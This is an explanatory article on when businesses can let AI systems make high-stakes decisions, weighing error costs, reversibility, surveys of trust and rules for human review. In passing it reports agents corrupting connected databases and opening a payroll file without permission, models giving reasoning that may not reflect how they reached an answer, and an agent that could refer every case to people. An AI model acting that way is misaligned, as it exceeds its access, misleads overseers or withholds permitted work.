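# When an AI system can be trusted to make high-stakes business decisions

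## What changes when AI decides instead of advising

Automated decision-making in business is the use of software to make choices that take effect without a person approving each one. Banks have let software refuse card transactions for decades, and retailers have let it reorder stock. Now companies that once used AI to inform their staff also let it approve payments, set prices, screen job applicants and deal with customers, and somebody has to judge whether each handover is justified.

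An automated decision is a choice that takes effect without a person approving that particular case. A manager who signs a rule for paying all invoices under $500 has approved the rule but not the individual payments, so each payment is an automated decision. A decision is high-stakes when an error causes a large or hard-to-reverse loss, either to the company or to the person it concerns. For example, an applicant whom a lender wrongly refuses may lose a house, and that loss never appears in the lender's accounts. The consultant Guy Pearce overlooks this loss when he calls lending decisions relatively low-stakes because, at worst, the borrower defaults and the lender goes to court (Bonderud, *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website).

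Two kinds of AI system make high-stakes business decisions. A predictive model learns from past cases to output a score or forecast, such as the probability that a borrower will default. An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund. A score has no effect until someone attaches a rule to it, such as refusing anyone above 20%, whereas an agent can read a file, choose an action and carry it out in one run. IBM also notes that conventional automation gives the same output for the same input, while an agent may not. Either kind of system can advise or decide, depending on how a company sets it up.

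### One invoice, three arrangements

Suppose a supplier bills a food manufacturer $48,000 for 1,200 cases of jars at $40 a case. The manufacturer's warehouse logged 1,000 cases. The supplier insists that the other 200 came on a second truck two days later, so $8,000 is in dispute. The contract lets the supplier stop deliveries if payment is more than 30 days late.

When the AI system only summarises the dispute, an accounts clerk gets one page drawn from the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery notes and two weeks of email. She still has to decide what to do. While doing so, she will probably notice that a second delivery note is missing, because a second truck should have left one, and she can ring the warehouse to ask. No money moves until she acts, and her name goes on the payment. But she may no longer read the emails themselves, and if the summary omits the second delivery note,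 she is worse off than she would be with the original documents.

When the system recommends paying $40,000 and withholding $8,000, the clerk approves or rejects the proposal. Formally there is still a second look, but her job has shifted from working out an answer to checking one, and agreeing takes one click while disagreeing takes twenty minutes on the phone. People also tend to go along with automated advice, which psychologists call automation bias. The time for correction shrinks to however long the item sits in her queue. She is still the named decider, but if she approves 300 items in an eight-hour day, she has about a minute and a half for each, and an auditor can learn little from her name about who actually judged a given item.

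When the system pays or withholds on its own, nobody reviews the case before the decision takes effect. If it wrongly withholds the $8,000, the supplier will complain, perhaps after stopping deliveries, and someone will then review the case. But if it wrongly pays the full $48,000, the supplier has no reason to complain, and the error may never be found. Correcting an error now means recovering money or repairing a relationship instead of changing a draft. Nobody is named as the decision-maker either, and the people who bought the system, configured it and set its payment limit never saw the invoice.

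An AI system's errors can also spread further than a person's. A clerk who misreads a split delivery gets one invoice wrong, while a system with the same fault may get every split delivery wrong until somebody notices. *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) describes an agent that misinterprets one instruction and corrupts dozens of connected databases before any alert fires.

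When a clerk decided on invoices with an AI's advice, the clerk's involvement provided some delay, checking and accountability, even though nobody had designed it to. If the AI decides instead, the company can restore part of this by holding each payment for 48 hours, having staff check a sample, and making a named manager responsible for all the invoices.

### Whether a computer may decide at all

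The best-known objection to the last arrangement comes from a 1979 IBM training manual, which Bonderud quotes: a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". The argument depends on an unstated premise that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Companies routinely separate the two. A finance director answers for payments that her clerks make, and a shop manager answers for stock that software reorders.

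That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because accountability works before a decision as well as after it. A clerk who will have to explain a wrong payment takes more care, and she can tell a supplier why she withheld the money. A director who answers for 40,000 payments she hasn't seen still has some incentive to be careful, but she knows little about the individual payments. In Bonderud's article, Pearce adds that when many people share accountability, often no one ends up accountable.

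Large companies differ on where to put it. For KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm polled 204 US business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Asked who was accountable for business decisions that AI informs or executes, 34% pointed to a named senior executive and 32% to the chief executive or executive committee. Another 10% pointed to a central AI or risk committee. Only 14% chose the head of the business unit, who is probably the likeliest of these to recognise an odd invoice. (Legal responsibility is a separate matter, and a company cannot settle it by drawing an organisation chart.)

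The case for letting the system decide starts with the fact that human decisions are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Blake writes that review queues can stretch processing from milliseconds to hours, and that labour costs rise roughly in line with the number of transactions. If the disputed invoice waits five weeks in a queue, the supplier may stop deliveries even though nobody has made an error of judgement. Clerks also pay duplicate invoices, and two clerks may settle the same file differently. A fair test therefore compares the AI system with the clerks a company actually has, under their actual workload.

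Managers expect gains from AI agents. In a July 2025 survey reported in Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, 67% expected agents to bring better productivity or efficiency, 62% expected cost savings and 43% expected greater accuracy or fewer human errors. Among respondents whose organisations were using or piloting agents and had seen benefits, 40% reported better productivity or efficiency, 33% reported cost savings and 24% reported greater accuracy or fewer errors. Some of the shortfall may only reflect how early these projects were. Accuracy is the gain that matters most in a high-stakes decision, but fewer people expected or reported it than cost savings.

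The 1979 rule is too broad if read literally, because it could forbid software from reordering paper towels. But before a company hands a class of decisions to an AI system, a particular person should be accountable for the handover and know enough about the system to answer for it. The replies to the rule don't refute this narrower requirement. The efficiency argument is about error rates and costs in a given task, so a company can check it only by measuring them in that task.

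### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whatever would justify that reliance. People can easily trust a system that isn't trustworthy, or distrust one that is. The standard account of how people form trust in machines helps explain why. It comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See's review of research on how people work with automated equipment. They describe trust as an attitude, the belief that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to it. They argue that this attitude rests on three kinds of information.

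Performance is what the system does and has done. For the invoice system, that means its record on past disputes, including whether any involved split deliveries. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the job. A system that matches each delivery note to a line of the purchase order has a sounder method than one that uses the tone of the emails to infer who is probably right. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the company is using it for that. If a vendor designed a tool to read text off scanned invoices, its success at reading is little evidence that it can settle disputes.

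People can misjudge each of these. A fluent explanation looks like evidence of a sound process even if the system produced it after the fact. Three months without complaints look like good performance, but suppliers who are overpaid don't complain. Lee and See wanted trust to match what a system can do, because people who trust it too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little reject a useful tool.

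Confidence can also grow without any improvement in performance. *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, a July 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat, found that the share of organisations fully trusting automated tests of their AI agents had nearly tripled in a month. The share reporting an agent that passed its tests and then failed customers stayed at just under half. Most of the new trust came from organisations that had not yet had such a failure. They may have had better tests, fewer cases or good luck, and we can't tell which from their confidence.

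People can also rely on AI more than they trust it. The pollster Harris surveyed 800 senior executives for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software. According to Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, 86% relied on agents for daily work, and 72% would approve critical decisions by agents even when they could not review the reasoning. An executive who did so would be approving decisions without a proper check, like the clerk who has a minute and a half per invoice.

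### Where companies stand in 2026

Use of AI agents is growing, mainly in large firms. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. KPMG reported 62% in September 2026, but that figure includes organisations that are building or testing agents as well as those already using them.

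Figures on how far companies trust these agents seem to conflict because they measure different things. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services found that 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core processes. Plumb (2026) reported that the share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes fell from 75% to 56% between VentureBeat's July and August surveys. Blake cited a KPMG finding that the share of firms barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in a quarter.

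| Survey | Who answered | What the item covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 members of the magazine's audience with a part in technology decisions, at organisations that had at least considered agents | Which option best described the organisation's "current level of trust in agentic AI" | 6% full trust with core end-to-end processes; 43% limited or routine tasks only; 39% supervised uses or complex non-core processes; 8% no trust; 4% don't know |
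| Plumb, August 2026 | 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members; the result covers those whose organisations deploy agents | Whether the organisation lets certain code or system changes go live on automated test results alone, or is building towards that within a year | 56%, down from 75% in July |
| Blake, citing KPMG, third quarter of 2026 | Technology-sector leaders | Whether the organisation had identified high-risk uses where agents may not decide autonomously | 67%, up from 22% the quarter before |

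The 6% figure is the most relevant to the disputed invoice because the survey option gave "source-to-pay", the process from finding a supplier to making the final payment, as an example of a core process. A company that let an agent settle only small invoice disputes would probably have chosen "limited or routine" tasks, so 6% understates how many would delegate some payments. Only 9% of respondents said their organisation had fully deployed agents, so most were describing what they expected. The survey is also more than a year old. One of its two sponsors, Workato, sells software for coordinating agents and, in the same document, presents such software as the foundation of trust.

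VentureBeat's question was about software releases, and its 56% combines the 32% who already allowed unreviewed releases for specific low-risk agents or changes with the 24% who were building towards it. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that August's respondents included more people with the final say over AI purchases, but the fall appears within that group too, from 88% to 61%. However, each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group. Reported use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% over the same month, which is very fast for companies to adopt software, so the two groups may have come from rather different firms. In an earlier 2026 wave, which Machine Learning Times republished, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed releases was about two-thirds.

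The jump from 22% to 67% looks least reliable when the earlier figure is included. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), 64% of technology leaders had identified uses where agents may not decide, so the series runs 64%, 22%, 67%. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026) had 100 respondents. If the other quarters' samples were similar in size, chance differences in who answered would seldom produce a gap of more than about 12 points between two quarters. A change in the question, the answer options or the mix of firms is a more likely explanation than firms drawing up prohibitions, dropping them and restoring them within six months.

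Across all industries the change was much smaller, from 43% in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) to 49% in the third quarter. Even these figures come from differently worded items. The first-quarter item was in a list of ways to manage agent risk over the next 6 to 12 months, while the third-quarter item concerned high-risk scenarios that the organisation had already defined.

Survey wording also leaves unclear which arrangement a company uses. In KPMG's second-quarter poll, the most common way of managing agent risk, at 52%, was to have a person validate outputs without overseeing each action or decision. For the invoice, that could mean a clerk approves the payment beforehand or an auditor looks at it a month later. A count of firms with prohibitions does not show what they prohibit, because a firm that bars agents from hiring but lets them pay suppliers counts the same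 as one that does the reverse.

Respondents to all these polls were describing their own organisations, and their confidence is hard to check. In September 2026 KPMG reported that 73% of leaders were confident in their ability to manage AI risk at scale, up from 57% a quarter earlier. The same month, EY (2026) concluded from its own survey of senior AI executives that controls were not keeping pace with autonomous systems. VentureBeat's August survey came closest to measuring performance. Among organisations that test agents or other language-model features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the tests and then cause a customer-facing failure within the previous year. But that figure treats a firm with one failure in ten million decisions the same as a firm with a failure every week, and it doesn't show how many decisions were made or what the errors cost.

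## Choosing which decisions to automate

Before a company measures error rates, it has to pick the decisions worth measuring. In a 2016 Harvard Business Review article, Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University's business school, published a simple map for choosing them.

### Predictability and cost per error

*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) places decisions on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, or how much better than chance the best current systems perform. A coin toss is at the far left because no system can beat chance. Long-term investing is close to it, credit card fraud and spam are further right, and purely mechanical problems are at the far right. The vertical axis is cost per error, the loss from one wrong decision, measured in money or another unit.

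Dhar drew an upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, across the map. Machines may make the decisions below it, and people should keep those above it. The line slopes upward because costlier errors call for better prediction. He also drew a stricter, curved frontier that requires high predictability even when errors are only moderately costly.

A business that used accuracy alone to choose which decisions to automate would choose some of them wrongly. In a podcast interview with the Wall Street Journal's Gerry Baker, Dhar said that his trading algorithms are right 50% to 54% of the time, while a healthcare system might reach 75% or 80%. He trusts the trading algorithms more because a missed cancer can kill a patient, while a bad trade loses him a little money and a slight edge adds up over many trades.

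More data and better algorithms move a decision to the right on the map. In 2016 Dhar put diabetes prediction above the frontier because the best systems still made too many costly mistakes, but he expected genomic data to improve them. Heavier regulation moves a decision up by raising the cost of an error, while lighter regulation or reduced liability moves it down. For example, Dhar suggested that laws limiting the liability of driverless cars could help an insurance market emerge and so lower the cost per error.

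The liability example also shows a weakness in the map, which doesn't specify whose losses the vertical axis includes. A law that caps what a carmaker pays after a crash reduces the carmaker's losses but doesn't help the injured pedestrian. Anyone who uses the map should write down whose losses they are counting.

Dhar called the idea a trust matrix in a 2018 talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, and renamed it the "trust heatmap" in his book *Thinking with Machines*. According to the newsletter Acronym's *BTS*, the heatmap has the same two axes and frontier, and positions on it still change over time. For instance, relying on AI-written marketing becomes more costly if every firm's starts to sound alike. A company should therefore date its map and redraw it when the technology or the consequences change.

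### A price that must never be wrong

Researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research drew a similar grid in June 2026, after 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* calls it the AI Decision Matrix. One axis is risk, which covers how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. The other is ambiguity, which depends on how clearly the data determine the answer. Ambiguity overlaps with predictability, but it also covers decisions that have several reasonable answers. For example, two good marketers may never agree on a slogan, and then nobody can count the errors the way an auditor can count wrong payments.

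The matrix also divides each decision into three activities. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what counts as success. Acting means gathering information, making a choice and carrying it out. Learning means watching the results and changing the system.

| Type of decision | Who frames | Who acts | Who learns | Example at One New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: low ambiguity, low risk | People, who write the rules in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner watches for patterns | Grouping customers for a marketing campaign |
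| Consequential: low ambiguity, high risk | Leaders, who set the risk tolerance and limits | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory: high ambiguity, low risk | People and AI together, as the work goes on | AI, while people monitor it | The people or teams using the AI | Drafting campaign ideas |
| Strategic: high ambiguity, high risk | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

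One New Zealand, a telecommunications company, had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. They resolve over 60% of the questions customers ask in its app, and some can act on a customer's behalf. The company's leaders set one absolute constraint, that it could never get a price wrong for a customer. They used this constraint to decide which customer interactions an agent may handle and which need a person. They also try new agents on small groups of customers first.

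No AI system or call centre could literally meet that standard, but the rule is a useful way to divide up work. An agent has to deal with prices to upgrade a plan, but not to open a support ticket. A company using this rule might let agents copy prices from an approved list but have them send every discount or exception to a person.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a formal version of this approach for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Each critical kind of error, such as a wrong amount or a lost minus sign, has its own maximum rate. A system that exceeds any of these limits may not process documents automatically, however good its overall score. Because the limits allow a small rate of error, a company can test whether a system meets them.

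The evidence for the MIT matrix is thin. It comes from executives describing their own companies, and One New Zealand approved the material about itself. Nobody has compared firms that follow the matrix with firms that don't. The matrix also doesn't give companies a way to work out how many errors would be too many in a consequential decision such as the disputed invoice.

### The expected-loss test

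Dhar measured predictability against chance, but a company is usually choosing between a machine and its own staff. It can compare them by adding up what each would cost per case, including the errors. On this test, a company should automate when

e_A × L + m < e_H × L + r

Automating a decision costs no more than leaving it to a person when e_A L + m ≤ e_H L + r, where e_A is the AI system's error rate, e_H is the human error rate, L is the cost per error, m is the cost per case of monitoring the AI, and r is the cost per case of having a person handle it. The highest error rate the company can accept from the AI is therefore e_H + (r − m)/L.

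Suppose clerks make the wrong decision in 0.4% of cases and cost $20 per case, while monitoring the AI costs $2 per case. Automation then saves $18 per case, or $180,000 over 10,000 cases, before counting the cost of errors.

| Cost per error (L) | Full cost per case with a clerk | Highest acceptable AI error rate | Extra errors the saving pays for, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20.40 | 18.4% | 1,800 |
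| $1,000 | $24 | 2.2% | 180 |
| $8,000 | $52 | 0.625% | 22.5 |
| $50,000 | $220 | 0.436% | 3.6 |

The AI can be wrong 46 times as often as the clerks and still be worth using when an error costs $100, but at $50,000 per error it has to be almost as accurate as they are.

The human error rate also matters much more when the stakes are high. If the clerks' true rate is 0.3%, the limit at $50,000 falls to 0.336%, and a system that errs in 0.4% of cases no longer passes. At $100, the same correction lowers the limit only from 18.4% to 18.3%. So a company that hasn't measured its clerks' error rate can't apply the test to its most important decisions.

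Lonkar derives almost the same rule for deciding when a person should check a machine's reading of a document. Review is worthwhile when the chance of a machine error exceeds the reviewer's error rate plus the ratio of the review cost to the cost of an error. A wrong total on an invoice usually costs more than a misspelt street name, so a company shouldn't demand the same confidence for every field.

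The human handling cost should include losses from delay as well as the clerk's time. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines L as the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one error. When that amount is uncertain, the paper recommends trying a range of values, because the best choice often stays the same across much of the range.

Different errors in the same task can also have different costs, as *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) stresses. Suppose wrongly paying the supplier costs $8,000, while wrongly withholding the money stops deliveries and costs $50,000. A system that errs in 0.5% of cases would cost the company an average of $40 per case if all its errors were wrong payments, but $250 if they were all wrongly withheld payments. The company should multiply the rate of each kind of error by its cost and add the results.

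A company can also hand over only some cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* that automation includes choosing which cases the algorithm gets, which requires estimating both machine and human error for each case. Suppose 90% of invoice disputes involve a single delivery, where the AI errs in 0.2% of cases, and 10% involve split deliveries, where it errs in 5%. Its overall error rate is 0.68%, so it fails the test at $8,000 per error. If the clerks' error rate is 0.4% for both kinds, the AI easily passes the test for single deliveries, and the company could automate those and leave split deliveries to the clerks.

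### Rare disasters and repeated errors

A trial can badly underestimate the average loss when a few errors are enormous. If one case in 10,000 ends in a $5 million loss, that adds $500 to the expected cost of every case, far more than the $18 saving. But about nine times in ten, a trial of 1,000 cases would include no such loss, and the company would enter a much lower L into the test. Dhar thought that unfamiliar cases were perhaps the biggest obstacle to automation, because nobody knows how a machine will act in them and the outcome could be much worse than usual.

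Automating a decision can be reckless even when a firm has correctly estimated that it will gain on average. Suppose automation saves a firm $1.8 million a year but brings a yearly 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $500 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the firm gains $1.3 million a year on average. But if the firm is worth only $200 million, one such loss would bankrupt it and leave its creditors and suppliers to absorb the other $300 million. A company should decide separately how large a loss it could survive, and then make larger ones impossible, for example by blocking any automatic payment above a fixed amount. If it can't, it should not let the AI make the decision, even when the average gain is large.

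Repetition causes a different problem. Clerks with a 0.4% error rate will make about 40 errors in 10,000 invoices. If their mistakes are unrelated, the total will nearly always fall between 25 and 55. A system might instead have a 1-in-250 chance of containing a fault that makes it decide every invoice wrongly. It also averages 40 errors, so the expected loss is the same. But if the fault is present, all 10,000 decisions are wrong, and at $8,000 each the company loses $80 million instead of about $320,000.

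A single repair can fix a fault that many cases share, so the damage depends on how many cases pass through before somebody notices. If staff check the results after every 500 invoices and would recognise the fault, the worst case falls to $4 million. A company should therefore estimate the loss from a whole batch of automated decisions as well as the loss from one.

When many companies use the same system, it can also repeat the same error about a person at each of them. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, assessed for 156 employers. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. An applicant would need to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%,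 compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The researchers did not test whether the vendor's assessment games predict job performance, so some of these rejections may have been correct. But for an applicant whom the models misjudge, each further rejection does more harm than the last, and no single employer sees all the rejections.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions the general claim that a shared algorithm makes people more likely to face rejection everywhere. The pymetrics data support that claim, but they come from only one vendor. Switching vendors may not help much, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to make the same mistakes. In MarketWatch's *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, Dhar warned that financial markets could suffer bigger shocks if everyone acts on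 the same AI signal. The harm from an error can therefore depend on how many other firms make it at once. For example, a jar supplier can survive one customer wrongly withholding payment, but perhaps not all its customers doing so in the same week.

### Whether anyone can undo the decision

If a company catches and reverses an error, the loss is limited to the cost of the correction plus any harm done in the meantime. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out criteria for automating software work, ranks reversibility above even the severity of the harm because reversibility "converts an error into a cost".

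A company can recover a mistaken payment only if it notices the error. Suppose recovering a mistaken $8,000 payment takes $200 of staff time. If the company notices 70% of such payments, the average cost per error is $2,540, and it can accept an AI error rate of up to 1.1%. If it notices only 10%, the average cost is $7,220 and the limit falls to 0.65%, barely higher than if recovery were impossible. The 10% figure may be more realistic, because overpaid suppliers rarely complain.

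Undoing an action fully is also harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes, from R0 for those that only read information to R4 for those such as disclosure to outsiders. They set three requirements for exact restoration:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can restore that state without anyone else's help.
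- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A completed payment fails the last two conditions because the supplier has the money and must agree to return it. A payment held in the company's own queue for 48 hours can meet all three, so adding a delay can make a decision safer to automate without improving the AI.

People disagree about what counts as reversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample of agents' tools with AI assistance, his ratings matched the project's own draft labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and in most of the mismatches he rated the tool's actions harder to undo. This is a good reason for a company to try the recovery procedure itself before relying on a vendor's label, although the review was not an independent accuracy test. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a refund doesn't prove the harm was limited. A customer whose rent payment bounced because of a wrong charge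 may get the money back and still owe a late fee.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises companies to require human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Under the expected-loss test, such actions do not automatically require a human. If clerks and the AI are equally accurate and neither can reverse a mistake, replacing the AI with a clerk adds $18 to the cost of each case without reducing expected losses.

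When a decision is irreversible, waiting has a value that the test leaves out. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who treated making an irreversible commitment as equivalent to exercising a financial option when the outcome is uncertain and the timing is flexible. Whoever commits now gives up the chance to learn more first. In the invoice dispute, the missing delivery note might arrive tomorrow, so the company should compare paying and refusing with waiting. A company can still maximise expected utility by including waiting among the options it compares, so *Metis AI* goes too far in concluding that this method fails for irreversible decisions.

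When an agent works in several steps, the harm from one wrong step can include the harm from later steps based on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action limits which corrections remain possible. If an agent wrongly cancels a purchase order and then rejects three deliveries against it, the company has four problems to repair.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this spread of errors. In the model, reviewing an action costs c, an unreviewed action does expected harm h, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then (c − h)/(2βh), if this lies between 0 and 1. With a review cost of $20, harm of $6 and β of 1.5, the share is 78%. If errors didn't spread, it would be 100%, because the $6 harm is less than the $20 review cost. The figures are illustrative, and β would be hard to measure,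 but the model gives a reason to keep reviewing some actions even when review costs more than the average harm it prevents.

### Losses that customers bear

A company can pass the expected-loss test by leaving other people's losses out of L. Suppose that wrongly refusing a borrower costs a lender $2,000 in lost profit and costs the borrower $30,000. As before, a human decision costs $20, an AI decision costs $2, and humans are wrong in 0.4% of cases. If the lender counts only its own loss, it can accept an AI error rate of up to 1.3%, but if it also counts the borrower's loss, the limit falls to 0.456%. A system that is wrong in 1% of cases would therefore pass only if the borrower's loss is left out.

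Published estimates can have the same gap. Zellinger and Thomson estimated the cost of a medical misdiagnosis from malpractice claims by multiplying a payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a misdiagnosis leads to a claim, roughly 1 in 1,500, to get $333. That may be a fair estimate of what an error costs the provider, but it leaves out the harm to the great majority of misdiagnosed patients, who never sue. A hospital that used it would accept far too many errors.

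Even when L includes customers' losses, it doesn't show which customers bear them. Across all the applications in the pymetrics data, the vendor's models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, they found adverse impact on Black applicants in about 11% of the positions they could assess. A company should therefore calculate losses for each group and each kind of decision, and set a limit for each. Otherwise a small saving on many cases can outweigh a serious loss to a few people.

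### When no error rate would settle the matter

For some decisions, nobody can measure a useful error rate. A food manufacturer may buy a competitor once in twenty years, and its directors may still disagree ten years later about whether the purchase was a good decision. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment* argues that past data become less useful as uncertainty deepens. It cites US Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who had called the risk of inflation small and admitted in 2022 that she had been wrong. Her mistake shows that human forecasters can fail under uncertainty too. The better reason to leave such a decision with directors is that they can explain their assumptions, change course and answer for the result.

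An error rate that was correct when measured may also stop applying once people adapt to the system. If suppliers learn that an AI pays any dispute under $500 without asking for a delivery note, some will start filing false disputes for $499. The company then can't rely on an error rate from last year's honest invoices to decide whether to automate those payments, and a new measurement will hold only until suppliers find another weakness.

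Other objections to automation don't depend on accuracy. Dhar told Baker that society should probably forbid robots from arresting people at home over unpaid taxes, because of the kind of society that would create. That objection would remain even if the robots identified tax debtors more accurately than the police do. Some employers may likewise decide that only a person should dismiss an employee. They should decide this before paying for a trial of an AI system, because no result could change their decision.

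## Writing down the conditions before testing

Before a company tests an AI system, somebody should write down which results would justify handing over the decision and which would rule it out.

People who have already seen the results can usually find a reason to pass the system. Suppose a finance team agrees only that its invoice agent should be "accurate", and the agent then gets 9 of 1,000 disputes wrong. The project manager can point out that four of the errors involved suppliers with confusing delivery notes, that three were for less than $100, and that there were none in the last month. He may be sincere, and every point may be true. But if a poor system has a 10% chance of passing on any single measure, and the team tries five unrelated measures and reports the best one, the chance of a pass rises to 41%.

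*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a draft scheme for describing and testing banks' AI agents. It recommends setting floors, which are minimum acceptable results on individual measures, before the test runs begin. A safety floor applies however good the average is, as do Lonkar's error limits for document readers.

Written conditions also show whether different results would have led to a refusal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) defines a rubber stamp as approval that does not depend on the content of what is approved. It proposes that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form an outsider can test. A finance director meets this standard by writing "I will refuse if the agent overpays in more than 0.5% of cases", but not by writing "I am satisfied with the results".

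Nobody can foresee every kind of error, so some conditions will turn out to be wrong. A trial may reveal that the agent pays credit notes as if they were invoices, which nobody had thought to forbid. The company should then tighten its conditions immediately. To loosen a condition, it should give a written reason and retest the system on new cases, because otherwise it is choosing a limit it already knows the system meets.

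### What counts as a failure

A limit of 0.5% means little until the company decides what to count. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) adapt methods that engineers developed for other equipment. They draw a reliability claim as a triangle made up of a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence. The operating envelope is the range of cases, users, tools and conditions that the claim covers. They argue that the claim is not valid if any of the three parts is missing.

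Pan and colleagues count an unacceptable process as a failure, as well as a wrong result. An agent that pays the right supplier the right amount has still failed if it first opened a payroll file without permission. A language model that reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning has also failed, but this standard is hard to apply in practice because, as they warn, a model can produce a fluent chain of reasoning after the fact that may not show how it reached the answer.

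One definition of success includes cases where a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and refers the case to a person. This is sensible, but an agent that refers every case would never fail. A company that adopts the definition should also limit the share of cases an agent may refer.

Their main example shows how much the definition matters. They analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when driverless cars under test in California left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 of these and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, against 0.593 for Zoox. The count also misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. Similarly, a count of how often clerks correct an invoice agent misses the errors that nobody corrects.

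Evidence stops being valid when the system or its surroundings change materially. If a company alters the prompt, model, tools, policies or workflow, it has to record the change and retest whatever the change affects. This could become expensive when a vendor updates its model every few weeks. As a compromise, Hsu and colleagues suggest listing beforehand which changes cancel an approval, which need a partial retest and which don't matter. In their two fully worked examples, the approval also expires after a month.

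They illustrate the scheme with a bank's agent for payments that have run into problems. It may read files, analyse them, draft documents and write internal notes, but it may not move funds or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new model version, the bank suspends the approval until it has retested the agent. The scheme is a working draft, and they have yet to compile these profiles for real deployments and see whether decisions improve.

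### A record of good performance

A company also has to decide how good a record the system needs. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026) proposes that an AI system should meet all of these conditions before it acts alone on any activity:

- Its accuracy stays above the company's thresholds on every measure that applies to the activity.
- It has handled enough real transactions for chance not to explain the result.
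- During the measurement period, people made no corrections that involved high or critical severity outcomes.
- The audit trail is complete for all the activities measured.
- Every output comes with a rationale and an indication of confidence that reviewers can evaluate.
- Its new authority covers only the activity on which it has shown its performance.

This is a proposal from IDC, a market analyst, rather than a research finding. Philip Harris, who wrote it, drew on IDC's research into compliance and supplier-risk software. He doesn't report a test of whether companies that follow the six conditions have fewer failures.

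The list is useful because it makes companies look at their own transactions. A vendor's benchmark can't show how an agent handles one manufacturer's delivery notes, and IDC rejects such benchmarks as grounds for autonomy. But the list leaves the thresholds, volumes and definitions of severity to each company, and these are the hardest parts to write. It also requires a "statistically significant" volume without specifying what to compare, and a number of transactions isn't significant by itself. The company needs to know whether the results would be unlikely if the true error rate were above its limit.

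IDC relies heavily on how often people agree with the system. The concurrence rate is the share of AI outputs that human reviewers leave unchanged, and an override is a person's correction or reversal of an output. For supplier-risk work, IDC suggests reducing human review when concurrence is at least 98% and there are no high-severity overrides. For invoices and other finance work, it suggests doing so when the exception rate is low and there are no material errors, but its sample message from an invoice system requesting more authority still cites 98.8% concurrence. IDC calls a sustained fall in overrides the strongest available evidence, across all functions, that an activity is ready for automation.

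### Reviewers who approve everything

If a reviewer approves everything, the system's record will show 100% concurrence and no overrides, even if a tenth of its decisions are wrong.

The problem remains when reviewers catch some errors. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 1,000 invoices wrong and reviewers never change a correct answer. If they catch 27 of the errors, concurrence is 97.3% and the agent misses IDC's 98% mark. If they catch only 15, concurrence is 98.5% and the same agent passes because its reviewers are worse. Even with perfect reviewers, 98% concurrence would allow a 2% error rate, more than three times the 0.625% limit from the expected-loss test for errors that cost $8,000.

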